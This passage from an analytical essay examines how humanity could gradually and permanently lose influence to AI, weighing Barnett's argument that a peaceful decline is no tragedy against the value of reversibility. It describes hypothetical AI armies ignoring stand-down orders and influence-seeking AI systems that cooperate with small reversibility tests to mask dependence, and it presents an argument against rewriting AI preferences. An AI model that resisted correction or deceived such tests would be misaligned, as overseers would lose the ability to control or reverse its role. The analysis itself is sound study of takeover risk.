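The older scenarios at least sketch the missing step. In one version of Critch's story, people ask their governments to shut the automated companies down. The governments find that this would require a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them, so they don't do it. Christiano expects popular reform movements that lack a clear target, and countries that slow down to their own disadvantage. Voters in those countries might well change their minds as they fell behind.

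Comfort could also keep people from revolting. In the model, people who hold 5% of wealth and have a 10% chance of winning gain from a revolt on average. But that average matters little to someone whose income has doubled and who has a 90% chance of losing everything. Prosperous people rarely take such risks, especially when each can leave the fighting to others.

The argument can therefore supply the missing step only if people are comfortable or dependent enough not to resist, or if resistance has become hopeless. If it is hopeless because automated police would crush it, the arrangement depends on force, even if nobody ever has to use it. Kulveit and colleagues expect an AI-assisted security apparatus to contain any uprising, so their scenario depends partly on the threat of conflict.

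Jedlička grants that disempowerment could still happen. A failed uprising might even strengthen the existing order for decades or permanently. Events could also follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest broke out without warning.

### Whether a peaceful loss is still a loss

Barnett argues that a peaceful decline in human influence would not be a tragedy. Barnett defines this as a decline in which people keep their rights and much of their wealth, but their share of total wealth, status and decisions becomes very small. The decline would not count as peaceful if AI systems impoverished people by theft or made the planet too hot to live on.

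Barnett's moral argument compares AI systems to children. Society lets children grow up, acquire rights and become powerful, even if they turn out to want different things from their parents. Barnett sees no good reason to refuse the same freedom to an AI system with an equally sophisticated mind just because it isn't biological. Barnett imagines parents who genetically engineer children to exist only for their parents' benefit, and who forcibly rewrite the preferences of any child that develops its own. Most people would find this horrifying, but Barnett thinks it resembles what many researchers propose for AI.

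Barnett leans towards the view that preferences are what matter morally, and expects advanced AI systems to have preferences as rich as people's. Both claims are uncertain. If the AI systems that inherited the world had no experiences or interests, people would have given up their influence for nobody's benefit. Barnett agrees that society should extend freedoms to AI cautiously, since nobody yet knows how AI systems would use them.

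The comparison with children also fails because a child takes about 20 years to raise, while an AI system could be copied a million times overnight. A reader of Barnett's essay also argued that AI systems competing for work with copies of themselves would probably earn little more than the cost of running them, while people start with all the wealth. In that case, a large peaceful transfer of wealth to AI would happen only if people chose it, by giving AI systems money or passing laws that raised their pay.

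The opposing view is that humanity loses its future choices if it loses control, however pleasant life may be at the time. Influence is useful partly because it lets people correct mistakes. Suppose people can either let AI manage everything permanently or give up 5% of the benefits to keep the power to reverse course, because their checks slow things down. If they can correct any serious mistake, the reversible arrangement gives them 95% of the possible benefits. The permanent one gives them all the benefits if it turns out well and, in the worst case, none if it turns out badly. If failure would leave them with nothing, the permanent arrangement is better only if they are more than 95% sure that it will turn out well. Few people would be that confident about AI systems whose successors don't exist yet.

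This argument has a limit, because every generation already loses control of the future to the next. People in 1700 would have objected to much of what their descendants did, and few people now regret that they couldn't prevent it. But those descendants could still change course, and did so many times. A permanent transfer of control to AI would take that ability away from future generations without their consent.

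Barnett's argument is therefore a good reason not to treat every decline in humanity's share of power as a catastrophe. If AI systems turn out to have interests, people would owe them some of the world's resources and some say in how others treat them. But the argument is a much weaker reason to accept an irreversible transfer of power now, while people don't know whether AI systems have interests at all. If people wait, they can still share more power later. Waiting has a moral downside too, if in the meantime people create AI systems that deserve freedom and deny it to them.

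### How to tell delegation from permanent loss

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, published in October 2026, distinguishes how much influence people have now from the chance that they will lose it forever. People can have very little influence for a time and still be able to recover it.

To keep influence in this sense, people need working institutions through which they can set important goals, challenge decisions and change the rules for AI. They don't need to supervise every action or understand every machine. For example, a parliament that lets an independent central bank set interest rates has delegated a major decision, but the loss isn't permanent, because parliament can change the law next year and the bank will comply.

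A government is in a different position if its automated army would ignore an order to stand down, even if it has never given that order. The same is true of the people Christiano describes in a 2021 interview with AXRP, an AI safety podcast. They have handed their work to the equivalent of 100 billion AI employees, and eventually they can't undo this because it is opposed by nearly everyone who does anything in the world, most of whom are AI systems.

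As people's share of income shrinks, an arrangement they could once have reversed can become permanent. Suppose it would cost 5% of total output to rebuild essential services that people could run themselves. That is a tenth of people's income if they receive half of all income, but all of it if they receive 5%. Below that share, they can't pay for the rebuilding without help from whoever controls the rest, even though they might have more ordinary goods than ever.

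Because people can permanently lose influence without a disaster, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* adds the probability of permanent loss involving a civilisation-scale catastrophe to the probability of permanent loss without one. To use invented numbers, suppose the chance of such a catastrophe is 10%, and the chance that it would lead to permanent loss is one in five. That contributes 2% to the total risk. If there is also a 5% chance of permanent disempowerment without a catastrophe, the total is 7%, and an assessment limited to violence or collapse would miss most of it. The paper gives no estimates of its own.

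Permanence is also very hard to prove. Fifty years without a recovery would not show that recovery was impossible, and a government's legal right to take back control does not show that it could. People could test this by reversing something small, such as running a hospital or a tax office without AI for a week, or replacing an AI manager that has done nothing wrong. If the test fails, they will learn where they depend on AI while they may still be able to do something about it. If it succeeds, they will know only that they can take back that much, because AI systems that sought influence would have a strong reason to cooperate with a small test.
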